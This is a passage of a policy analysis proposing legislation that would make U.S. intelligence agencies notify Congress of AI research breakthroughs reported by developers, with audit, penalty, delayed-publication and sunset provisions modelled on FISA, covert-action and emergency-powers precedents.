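Section 609 would probably make matters worse. It limits the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Its Republican supporters reasonably want to keep the agencies out of domestic affairs, but an agency could then argue more easily that an American company's research speed has nothing to do with intelligence. Section 705 would require reports to the committees before the intelligence agencies deploy AI in novel ways. Like Deeks's AI determination, it covers what the government does with AI, not what developers tell the government. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot for the NSA to share threat information with developers, which would increase the number of conversations to log.

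The House bill focuses on the inspector general (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). It would give Fox's office law-enforcement powers, which Fox says 25 other inspectors general already have. He expects these powers to let his investigators preserve evidence and compel testimony. The powers would help most in investigating crimes, but failing to send a notice is not a crime unless Congress makes it one.

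Neither bill appears to have become law. The Senate committee approved its version by 14 votes to three on 20 May, and it has been on the Senate calendar since. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), H.R. 9624, dates from 9 July, and the House committee passed it on 20 July. Congress often attaches the intelligence bill to the annual defence bill, which this year is H.R. 8800. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists House debate on that bill but no final law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

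### Whistleblowers at the developer

The developer's engineers know what the company told the NSA, but they have less protection. The intelligence whistleblower law covers employees of the agencies' contractors, but probably not an engineer at a company that briefs the NSA voluntarily, without a contract.

California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's law. It mainly covers staff whose job is to manage serious safety risks, and a tripling of research speed may not be a catastrophic danger. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations, including to Congress. Neither measure is suited to protecting an engineer who notices that the *government* broke a duty to report.

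Unlike the analyst, an engineer could tell a committee about the speed of the company's research without needing security instructions, because that information is ordinarily a trade secret and not classified. The engineer's main risks are being fired and being sued over a confidentiality agreement. A one-sentence provision in a notice law could remove both risks.

### Penalties for not notifying

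| Penalty | What sets it off | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld funds | A missing report or certification | Needs no court or prosecutor | Money is hard to trace, and a badly aimed cut harms security work |
| Personal certification | A knowingly false signature | Puts a named official at risk | The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute |
| Subpoena | A decision by a committee or its chair | Can reach a company's documents | Slow against officials who refuse |

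Covert action again offers a model. Section 3094 of title 50 forbids any agency to spend money on a covert action until the president has signed a finding. But the ban ends once the president signs, even if Congress has not been told. President Reagan signed the finding of January 1986 and hid it from the committees, so a ban worded this way would not have stopped the arms sales to Iran.

It is also hard to decide what money to withhold when an agency fails to deliver an AI briefing. Listening to a developer costs almost nothing, and a ban on spending money on it would only leave the government knowing less. Cutting the budget of the NSA's AI Security Center would punish the people who find the weaknesses. It would be better to withhold travel money from the responsible official's office. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the defense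 secretary's office until the Pentagon gave Congress, among other things, unedited videos of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Congress could withhold the same share of the NSA director's travel budget until an overdue report arrived.

Congress can withhold money effectively only if it knows where the money is. The House intelligence bill states that a "significant" amount of intelligence funding is missing from the budget documents agencies send to the committees, and it would forbid agencies to conceal financial information from the committees. Until agencies report their funding more fully, an agency could cover a cut in one account with money from another.

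A certification rule would require the agency's head to sign a statement every 90 days that the log was complete and every required notice had gone out. Lying in a document that the law requires an official to send to Congress is a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. Directors who have to sign usually ask their deputies to sign too, which gives a deputy who knows about the day-0 message a reason to speak up.

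Prosecution would be unlikely, though. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate intelligence committee that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Leaked documents showed within months that it did. Clapper apologised, and the Justice Department never charged him. Written certifications would make such cases somewhat easier to prosecute, because an official could not claim to have misunderstood a question at a hearing. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so an official who signed a false certification could still be charged after the administration that wanted it had left office.

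Subpoenas work best on people who are willing to talk. In May 2026 a CIA officer testified at a public Senate hearing under a subpoena from the committee's Republican chairman. The CIA accused the committee of acting in "bad faith" by not telling the agency first, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, but the testimony went ahead. A subpoena can likewise help a developer that is willing to talk but wants to keep the NSA's goodwill, because the company can say that it had no choice.

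These paragraphs would add the audit and the penalties to the model clause:

> (q) Each covered body shall record in a single log, within five days, every contact with a developer about non-public AI capabilities or research. Anyone who took part in the contact may see the entry.
>
> (r) Every 90 days the inspector general of the intelligence community, with the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense and Commerce departments, shall compare the log with the notices, examine a sample of other entries and the model-access records, and interview staff. They may demand a developer's record of its contacts with any federal official, including White House staff.
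>
> (s) Within 30 days, they shall report to the committees and the agency heads on the same day. No official may stop the audit. An official who withholds a record from the audit shall give the committees the reasons within seven days.
>
> (t) If the report is 30 days late, or the lead inspector general's post has been vacant for 60 days, the Government Accountability Office shall carry out the audit with the same powers and access.
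>
> (u) Every 90 days the head of each covered body shall personally certify, after reasonable inquiry, that the log is complete and that the committees have received every required notice, or list the exceptions.
>
> (v) If a certification is more than 15 days late, the head's office may spend no more than three-quarters of its yearly travel budget until the committees receive it.
>
> (w) A wilful failure to notify is an urgent concern. An employee of a covered body or a developer may report it to an inspector general or the committees, and need not wait more than seven days for security instructions. Nobody may punish the employee for the report or enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent it.

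The audit would take agencies some time, and developers might dislike handing over their call lists. Paragraph (r) requires only lists of contacts, not their contents, and only when the auditor demands them. The inspectors general would also need money for a few people who work only on these audits. Fox already has more than 30 open investigations and says his office has to triage.

### If the executive refuses

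Now suppose the president orders the NSA not to tell Congress about the tripling. No notice arrives on day 3. The director won't sign a false certification, so no certification arrives on day 90, and after day 105 the director's office loses the use of a quarter of its yearly travel budget. The committees now know that something is wrong, but they don't know what it is.

Congress could subpoena the director. If the director refused on the president's orders, the House or Senate could vote to hold the director in contempt, but the Justice Department has long declined to prosecute officials who withhold information because a president told them to. A lawsuit would take so long that the day-0 news would be worthless by the time it ended. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and didn't interview him until June 2021.

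A subpoena to the developer is more promising, and it has a close precedent. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked it to help with wiretaps that no judge had approved. The company was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it, arguing that disclosure would harm national security. A federal appeals court considered the case twice without declaring an outright winner. It pressed both sides to negotiate, then set up a procedure for the subcommittee's staff to check the department's edited memos against a small sample of the originals. Legislators who subpoenaed an AI company today could expect a similar fight and perhaps a similar compromise, but the AT&T dispute also lasted more than a year.

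The executive seems ready for a confrontation with Congress. In November 2026, with Democrats about to take the House, White House counsel William Scharf warned that some coercive oversight tactics could be criminal. Representative Robert Garcia answered that Congress does not need White House approval to oversee the executive branch, according to EconoTimes' *White House Counsel Warns Abusive Oversight Tactics Could Prompt Criminal Scrutiny*.

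Congress has stronger options. The Senate can refuse to confirm the president's nominees, either chamber can hold up a spending bill the president wants, and the House can impeach. Each requires a majority willing to use it. The president can also veto any new penalty, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The penalties therefore have to be in the original statute and start automatically. Even so, losing a quarter of a travel budget won't stop a president who is determined to keep the secret.

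The quickest way past a refusal is paragraph (j), which lets the developer tell the committees whatever it told the NSA. A telephone call from the developer could end the dispute on the day it began. It is much less certain that a company that sells to the government, and needs its permission to export, would make that call against the president's wishes.

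## Publishing the information after a delay

If the NSA obeys the model clause, some 50 legislators and their technical staff will know by day 3 that a developer's research has tripled in speed. The other members of Congress won't know this when they vote on an AI bill, and neither will the public. Delayed public reporting would end the secrecy by requiring the government to publish the notice, or something drawn from it, after a fixed time.

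Publication would also let the committees tell colleagues and voters why they wanted to change a bill.

### Counts, summaries and redacted notices

The lightest duty would be to publish the number of notices sent. A law could instead require publishing an unclassified summary of each notice, or the notice itself after a declassification review, in which officials black out the parts they decide cannot be made public.

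| Publication | What the public would read about day 0 | What a rival developer could infer | What a foreign state could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | "Seven notices between January and June" | Very little, unless the number is tiny | Whether warnings are becoming more frequent |
| Summary | An American developer says its research is three times as fast, and the government has not confirmed it | That a tripling is possible, and perhaps who achieved it | That the American lead may be growing, and that there is something worth stealing |
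| Redacted notice | The date, the developer's measure, what the NSA checked and whether it asked for a pause | How the company uses its agents and computing power, if the redactions are careless | What the NSA knew, and how it checks developers' claims |

A count of notices reveals more if it is broken down by subject. Suppose the figures for one half-year include a single notice about research speed, and only *m* companies could plausibly have prompted it. An outsider who guesses at random has a 1/*m* chance of naming the right company. A rival among those companies can rule itself out, so its chance is 1/(*m* − 1), or one in two if there are three companies.

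A single total for all kinds of notice avoids most of this. The USA FREEDOM Act, a surveillance law of 2015, goes further and lets companies use bands, such as 0 to 499, to report how many secret orders they receive. Bands would not suit AI notices, which will probably be few. The public would most want to know whether the number was zero, and a band that starts at zero hides that.

Summaries meant to inform voters carry a different risk, because they might speed up the AI race. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own AI research. News of a tripling could have the same effect. Charnock and colleagues would reduce such risks with short delays and high-level summaries. Competitors also know a good deal already, since engineers change employers and Anthropic has published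 estimates of its own speed-up.

### Surveillance-court opinions

The longest experience with such a duty comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves intelligence surveillance in secret. Since 2015, the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* has required the director of national intelligence to review every opinion of the court that contains a significant interpretation of law, and publish it "to the greatest extent practicable". The director may publish a redacted version. To withhold an opinion completely, the director must decide that national security requires it and publish an unclassified summary of the legal ruling, written by the attorney general.

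For nine years the law set no deadline, and the government was slow to apply it to older opinions. More than a year after the Act passed, the government had not released any opinion from before June 2015 under the new rule, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF sued in 2016 and eventually obtained more than 70 secret rulings, but the government persuaded a court that it could keep six others entirely secret.

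Some newer opinions have appeared much faster. On 11 July 2025, the government authorised the release of an opinion from that January, FISC (2025). A chart in *Appendix of Amicus Laura Donohue* (Donohue 2018) lists a 2017 opinion that the court released the day it was written. That opinion concerned public access to the court's own rulings, so it presumably contained little sensitive information.

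Patel considers the duty a success on the whole. The published opinions are usually partly redacted, but the public has learned from them how certain surveillance programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. Patel infers that the government could also publish more about national-security AI than people commonly assume. That seems right for the day-0 message, which is far simpler than a surveillance programme.

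In 2024 Congress added a 180-day deadline for declassifying FISA Court opinions. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the government ignored this deadline for an opinion dated 17 March 2026. The opinion concerned Section 702, under which agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants and also collect many Americans' messages. According to Baratta, the judge found serious problems with the tools that agencies use to filter searches of this material.

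Because the Senate was about to debate whether to renew Section 702, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who lead its intelligence committee, wrote to the administration asking it to publish the opinion within 15 days, but the administration did not. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, reproduces their letter. On 3 June Wyden (2026) told fellow senators that a classified letter describing the abuses was at the Senate's security office and urged them to read it before they voted, but he could not tell voters what it said.

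The 180th day after the ruling, 13 September, also passed without publication. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued on 24 November, when the opinion was 72 days overdue by that count. The government could argue that the deadline runs from the start of the declassification review, but even then it had passed by 28 October, because Cotton and Warner described the review as already under way when they wrote around 1 May. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, quotes the administration's promise to review such rulings "within 180 days of issuance", which counts from the ruling.

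EPIC may find the deadline hard to enforce because it sued under the Freedom of Information Act, as EFF had. In the EFF case, the U.S. government (2018) argued that courts hearing such lawsuits do not enforce other disclosure laws, and that the Act did not require it to write summaries of opinions it was withholding. According to EFF, a federal court in California agreed that EFF could not rely on the 2015 declassification rule in such a case. That ruling does not bind the court in Washington where EPIC sued, but the government will probably make the same argument there. Congress could avoid the problem by including a right to sue in the notice law.

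### Surveillance statistics and software flaws

Publishing numbers is easier than publishing documents, and agencies have done it more consistently, at least for surveillance. The 2015 Act imposed new reporting requirements, which the ACLU describes as a response to the abuses that Edward Snowden revealed. The director of national intelligence now publishes yearly statistics, such as the number of people the government targeted under Section 702, which was nearly 300,000 in 2024.

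The numbers can mislead without an explanation. For 2021 the director's office reported up to 3.4 million FBI searches for Americans' information. The report explained that more than half came from an effort to find potential victims of foreign hackers. Without that explanation, the total would have looked like spying on a vast scale. A sudden rise in AI notices could similarly mean that models had become more dangerous, or only that one developer had started contacting the NSA every week.

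The public record on software vulnerabilities is less complete. When a US agency discovers a flaw in a widely used program, officials decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for spying. Each year the director of national intelligence must tell the intelligence committees how many flaws entered the process, how many the government disclosed, and how many it excluded from review. The director must also publish an unclassified appendix giving the number disclosed and the number that the makers then fixed, under a clause included in FindLaw's *Reports on intelligence community participation in Vulnerabilities Equities Process of Federal Government*.

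Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* found that the director had made only one of these appendices public, although the duty covers years back to 2018. That one-page document, ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, lists 39 vulnerabilities disclosed in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new to the process and ten were flaws from earlier years that officials had reconsidered. According to the appendix, the number fixed "is unknown".

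Even the figure of 39 is hard to interpret, because the public doesn't learn how many flaws the government kept secret. Thirty-nine would be most of 45 flaws but less than a tenth of 400. For the same reason, a count of AI notices needs to be published with the number of contacts with developers, which the contact logs can supply. A report of seven notices and 400 recorded contacts would at least give outsiders something to question.

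### CAISI's reports on AI models

No law required CAISI to publish the results of its model tests, but it did so voluntarily. On 9 June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order to pause came as concern grew that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

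Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in testing and did not ask for secret results. He argued that open findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe ones. He asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". No public answer is known. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the commerce secretary to provide the specific justification by 1 September.

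CAISI did publish again, but every model evaluation that NIST lists since June is of a Chinese model. In July, CAISI released an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It later added a report on GLM-5.3. The Kimi study refers to the American models used for comparison only as a group, the "most cyber-capable U.S. models". Khanna (2026) cites reporting that CAISI no longer publishes its findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

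There may have been a good reason to pause, since a detailed report on how well Mythos attacks networks could help an attacker choose a tool. But because the publications were voluntary, no official had to sign an order, give a written reason or say when the pause would end. Outsiders learned of it from a leak. The surveillance-court opinion is secret too, but it had a deadline, which CAISI's publications don't, so anyone can count the days since then, and EPIC had a date to cite when it sued. If publishing the day-0 news were also discretionary, the administration could suppress it by doing nothing.

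The framework for testing American models has been almost as secret. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The group Protect Democracy then obtained 132 pages of records through a freedom-of-information request and lawsuit, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

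### Setting the delay

A secret about a capability is most valuable while one developer has that capability to itself. Suppose the nearest follower is *g* days behind at its present pace, and its research then becomes *f* times as fast. It will match the leader's day-0 agents after

*g* / *f* days

The formula doesn't include the leader's tripled speed, because the day-0 agents don't improve as the leader advances. If a follower is 180 days behind and becomes one and a half times as fast, it will have equally good agents by day 120 and might then triple its own speed.

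Estimates of *g* for Chinese developers vary between about three and eight months:

- CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, trailed the best American models by about eight months (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026)).
- GLM-5.2 came out in June with overall capabilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from December, a gap of six months. In cyber operations it matched an Anthropic model from February, a gap of four, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).
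- Khanna's letter mentions experts who put the gap at three to six months.

In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An Anthropic model first did this in April. By late July Kimi K3 had also done it, in one attempt out of ten, and the testers concluded that the capability was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models". The best models succeeded in seven attempts out of ten, so followers may acquire a capability some time before they can rely on it.

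The table covers three possible delays and three values of *g*, and assumes that the follower's pace stays the same. The last column shows how much research the day-0 developer completes before publication, measured by how long that research would have taken at its old pace.

| Publication after | If the gap is 90 days | If the gap is 180 days | If the gap is 240 days | Developer's research by then |
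|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Lead has just ended | 90 days of lead remain | 150 days remain | 270 days |
| 180 days | Lead ended 90 days ago | Lead has just ended | 60 days remain | 540 days |
| One year | Lead ended 275 days ago | Lead ended 185 days ago | Lead ended 125 days ago | 1,095 days |

These estimates probably understate the lead in one respect, because they compare released models and a developer may brief the NSA well before a release. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations in April and released a public version about two months later. Adding 60 days to each gap would leave 120 days of lead after a 180-day delay in the slowest case. But another American developer would probably catch up sooner than a Chinese one.

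A year is too long on any of these figures, because followers would have had the same capability for months before the public learned of it. A reasonable starting point is 180 days for a detailed account of what a model can do. A summary of the day-0 news could come out after 90 days because it contains no instructions. Even if the developer were still three months ahead, a rival would learn only that somebody had tripled the speed of research. That might prompt the rival to invest more in its own agents, which is a real drawback, but a modest one compared with leaving voters 360 days of research behind instead of 180.

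### Attack methods and repairs

News of a speed-up in AI progress becomes harmless with time, but an attack method stays dangerous until the computers it works on are fixed. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw that the NSA had been secretly exploiting. The NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw leaked in April. In May the WannaCry attack used it against hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the fix, and in June the NotPetya attack used it again. *Auditing the Government’s Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law-journal article, uses both attacks to illustrate the risks governments take when they stockpile flaws. A rule that released attack methods as soon as a fix existed would have released this one at least three months too early.

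Encryption is an even harder case because a spy agency can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later. An attack on an old code therefore remains useful against stored messages after everyone has switched to a new one. Officials might reasonably keep the mathematics of the attack secret for years. But people must know that a code is weak before they will replace it, so officials should disclose the weakness early, even if they withhold the method.

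Secrecy won't protect an attack method indefinitely. If other developers are three to eight months behind the leader, one of their models may find the same attack within that time, even if nothing is published. Officials can therefore use the gap between developers to estimate how long they have to get systems repaired.

### The extension rule

Officials will sometimes need more time, and an extension with no limit tends to become permanent. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all government records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017, unless the president certified that continued secrecy was necessary. Presidents Trump and Biden each postponed part of the release more than once. These paragraphs would give the model clause a publication date and a capped extension:

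> (x) Every six months the Government Accountability Office (GAO) shall publish the number of notices the committees received (even if it is zero), the number that came late, the number of contacts with developers in the logs, and a short explanation of any large change.
>
> (y) With each full report, the responsible official shall send the committees and GAO a public summary. The summary shall state the main fact, the size of any advance and any request the government made to the developer. It may omit the developer's name, and shall omit any detail that would help someone carry out an attack. The summary ceases to be classified 90 days after the event that required the notice, and GAO shall publish it that day.
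>
> (z) The responsible official may personally postpone the summary twice, by up to 90 days each time. The official must explain in writing to the committees how the summary would help someone attack unrepaired systems, identify a secret intelligence source, or give a foreign state a specific advantage. Embarrassment, commercial harm and promises of confidentiality are not grounds. On each publication date that the official postpones, GAO shall publish the official's name, the ground and the new date.
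>
> (aa) If the official has supplied no summary by the publication date, GAO shall publish the date of the notice and the paragraph of this section that required it.
>
> (bb) Within 365 days of the event that required the notice, the official shall publish the notice, except for trade secrets and parts that meet a ground in paragraph (z). The official may withhold an attack method until the director of CISA certifies that the owners of critical systems have repaired them and that releasing the method would not expose stored messages. The official shall review every omission each year.
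>
> (cc) Any person may sue to enforce paragraphs (x) to (bb).

In the day-0 case, the NSA's director writes the summary by day 14, and GAO publishes it on day 90. If the director postpones publication twice, the summary comes out on day 270, a month after the slowest follower in the table has caught up. The redacted notice follows by day 365. If the director does nothing after sending the notice, the public still learns on day 90 that Congress received one about a major AI advance.

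Every period runs from the event, which avoids a dispute like the one over when the review of the surveillance-court opinion began. GAO publishes the summaries because it works for Congress, so an executive official can't block one by failing to release it. Paragraph (y) would set the date for declassification instead of leaving officials to choose it. A president might object that only the executive can declassify information, but since 2009 the executive's own rules have told officials to choose a date or event for automatic declassification when they classify something.

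Some directors will probably use both postponements routinely, since doing so requires little more than a published name and a written reason. Others may write a summary too vague to be informative, such as "a developer reported continued progress". The committees will have at least 76 days to compare the summary with the notice and demand a correction. They could not publish a better version without revealing classified information, so the requirement to state the size of an advance matters more than any other part of paragraph (y).

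A developer may also hesitate to brief the NSA if it knows that a summary will be published three months later, even one that doesn't name it. It could announce the speed-up itself before day 90, in its own words and with caveats. The public would then hear the news sooner, and from the people who measured it.

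## Setting expiry dates and updating the law

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Legislators may want one in an AI law because nobody can say what AI research will look like in two years. A drafter has to decide what should expire before deciding when, because what expires determines who benefits if Congress does nothing.

### What could expire

If the duty to notify expires, Congress can renew it only by passing a bill that the president signs, or by overriding a veto with two-thirds of each chamber. A president who dislikes the duty can therefore wait for it to lapse and veto the renewal. If the developer tells the NSA about its tripled research speed the day after the duty lapses, the agency doesn't have to tell Congress.

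If the agencies' authority expires instead, the executive has to ask for renewal, and Congress can demand overdue notices or contact logs in return. This works only if the agencies need authority from Congress. They don't need it to listen to a developer, and Trump created the early-access programme by executive order. So Congress would first have to forbid an activity by default and then allow it for a limited time.

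O'Keefe's proposal for the government's own AI systems includes a default ban, which he compares to the Posse Comitatus Act. That act bars regular troops from domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. For particularly risky systems, he suggests sunset clauses and a rule that breaking any required safeguard voids the approval.

Letting agencies' permission to listen to developers lapse by default would be a mistake, though. If it lapsed in a week when three developers wanted to warn the NSA about encryption, officials would have to refuse the calls. The power to restrict or delay a model is a better candidate for lapsing. Presidents evidently want that power, and the government would still hear about dangers while it was suspended.

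Each decision to limit who is told can also expire, as in the covert-action law's 180-day renewals and the 30-day limit in paragraph (l) of the model clause. A short period makes sense here because the reasons for secrecy change quickly. But it achieves little if the official who wants the secrecy can renew the decision indefinitely.

### Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the FBI ask the surveillance court to order businesses to hand over "any tangible thing" relevant to certain national-security investigations. This power, section 215, was due to expire at the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists nine expiry dates in all, the last being 15 March 2020.

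The first deadline led to changes. In the March 2006 renewal law, Congress required the FBI to give facts showing that the records were relevant to an investigation, and required one of three senior FBI officials to approve any request for library records. Congress also used that law to order the audit that later uncovered the FBI's "exigent letters".

The next four extensions, between December 2009 and May 2011, brought no comparable reform. The government had secretly persuaded the surveillance court that records of nearly all Americans' phone calls were "relevant". The public learned of this only in 2013, from Edward Snowden's leaks.

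Section 215 lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a day later. The Act ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records under section 215 and introduced the rule on publishing surveillance-court opinions. The expiry date forced Congress to vote on reform, which the leaks had made popular.

In March 2020 the House passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms, without a committee markup or floor amendments, according to EFF. The Senate passed an amended version in May by 80 votes to 16, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27*. The two chambers never agreed on a final text, so the lapsed power was not restored. Liu notes that investigators could still use it for investigations that had begun, or possible offences that had taken place, before the expiry date.

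### Section 702 and its 2026 deadline

Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, is more valuable to the agencies. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, by the government's account, it contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily briefing. Congress renewed it for two years in April 2024 and, in the same law, added the 180-day deadline for declassifying court opinions.

In April 2026 the House rejected both a five-year and an 18-month renewal, and Congress extended the power for ten days. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with wider criminal penalties for abuse (Peller and Pecorin, 2026, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*), but the bill did not become law. On 30 April, hours before the deadline, Congress extended the power for another 45 days without agreeing on substantial reforms. The House vote was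 261 to 111 (WYSU, 2026).

Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democrats turned against renewal, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. On 11 June, the House failed to pass another short extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports. Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June.

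The lapse had little immediate effect because in March the surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders continue until they run out, that the court can still enforce them, and that companies that comply keep their legal protection. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the lapse. Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, had written to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 6 June urging preparations for an executive order that would fill the gap "if necessary". An expiry date gives Congress less leverage if the president can replace the expired power by executive order.

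The March court opinion also stayed secret despite the April deadline. Wyden obtained the letter from Cotton and Warner as Congress granted the 45-day extension, but the two senators did not control the opinion, and the administration already had the extension it wanted. In October, Laperruque (2026) argued in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration was breaking the law by withholding the opinion. Congress would have done better to insist on publication before voting for the extension.

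Section 702 was still lapsed on 20 November. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds had described a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, wanted to finish before the new Congress met because he expected "a very different 702" to emerge afterwards. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. Himes and Wyden evidently both thought the lapse and the election had strengthened the reformers.

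### Emergencies that presidents renew themselves

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, including one President Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banking crisis in 1933 (Little, History.com). Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

Presidents have routinely renewed many national emergencies. They extended President Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in effect at 48, though other counts differ. Diamond's *One Emergency After Another* (2026) reports that Trump extended an energy emergency for another year in January 2026 without further explanation.

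Congress could originally end an emergency by a resolution of both chambers, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. As Diamond explains, ending an emergency against a president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Paragraph (l) of the model clause has the same weakness as the 1976 Act, because the president can renew a restriction on technical details every 30 days indefinitely. Congress should cap the number of renewals in the statute, so that ending a restriction doesn't need a new vote. Restrictions that protect the identity of a secret source should be exempt, since the danger to the source doesn't lessen after 90 days.

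### Whether renewal becomes routine

| Deadline | Outcome | Disclosure or reform |
|---|---|---|
| Section 215, first expiry | Extended, then renewed in March 2006 | Tighter standard for records, and an audit of the FBI |
| Section 215, 2009 to 2011 | Extended four times | No major reform |
| Section 215, June 2015 | Lapsed for a day, then renewed | End of bulk telephone collection, and publication of court opinions |
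| Section 215, March 2020 | Lapsed | None enacted |
| Section 702, April 2024 | Renewed for two years | 180-day deadline for declassifying opinions |
| Section 702, April 2026 | Extended twice | Letter seeking a court opinion, which the administration did not publish |
| Section 702, June 2026 | Lapsed, with collection continuing | None by late November |
| National emergencies, yearly | President may renew alone | A renewal notice, sometimes without new reasons |

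CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* calls the short extensions "a regular ritual for the Hill". A law-firm newsletter, *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020), said that Congress had usually kept the status quo through limited extensions, even after Snowden's disclosures.

The record largely supports them, with important exceptions. The largest reform, in 2015, came when legislators and voters already knew about an abuse and Congress had a deadline to act. Expiry dates had not revealed the bulk collection, and Congress repeatedly renewed section 215 while the public was unaware of the program. With AI, legislators would need the notices to judge whether a power deserves renewal. If the duty to send them expired along with the power, Congress would lose its evidence just when it needed to bargain.

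### One, two or five years

By one reasonable count, Anthropic introduced major new models in March and June 2024, February, May and November 2025, and April 2026, an average of five months apart. The table uses that interval. Its third column assumes that the developer's research stays at three times its old speed. The last column applies only if the duty to notify expires, and assumes that each renewal has a 90% chance of passing. That is close to the record of section 215, which was renewed at eight of its nine expiry dates if we count the 2015 renewal, which followed a one-day lapse.

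| Expiry after | Major models from one developer | Day-0 developer's research, at the old pace | Chance that the duty lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 or 3 | 3 years | 39% |
| Two years | About 5 | 6 years | 66% |
| Five years | 12 | 15 years | 90% |

None of these periods is short enough to keep pace with the models. A five-month period would be, but Congress would vote constantly and probably change little, as it did with section 702 in the spring of 2026. An expiry date is better used to make Congress reconsider a power, and the law needs a quicker way to update its technical definitions.

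Two years is the best of the three expiry periods for a power. Each Congress lasts two years, from January of one odd-numbered year to January of the next, and its unpassed bills then lapse. A two-year period lets every Congress decide once, but with a five-year period some Congresses would never have to vote. Yearly expiry would put every second deadline in an election year, and the vote could easily become a formality.

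The month of the deadline also matters, because a December deadline invites sponsors to put the renewal in the defence bill, which members find hard to vote down over one provision. In September, Congress is rushing to fund the government before the fiscal year ends. A deadline of 30 June in an odd-numbered year avoids both problems and gives a new Congress about six months to act, which is long enough to get new technical experts security clearances if the executive keeps to the 90 days in paragraph (m).

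### Keeping the definitions current

Some definitions hardly age. The model clause requires notice when research speed reaches one and a half times the last figure Congress received, so the baseline moves with the technology. If a developer's research speed multiplies by *g* each year, the time between notices is

ln 1.5 / ln *g* years

A developer would have to send a notice about every seven months at *g* = 2 and about every 64 days at *g* = 10. Even the faster rate would mean only five or six notices a year.

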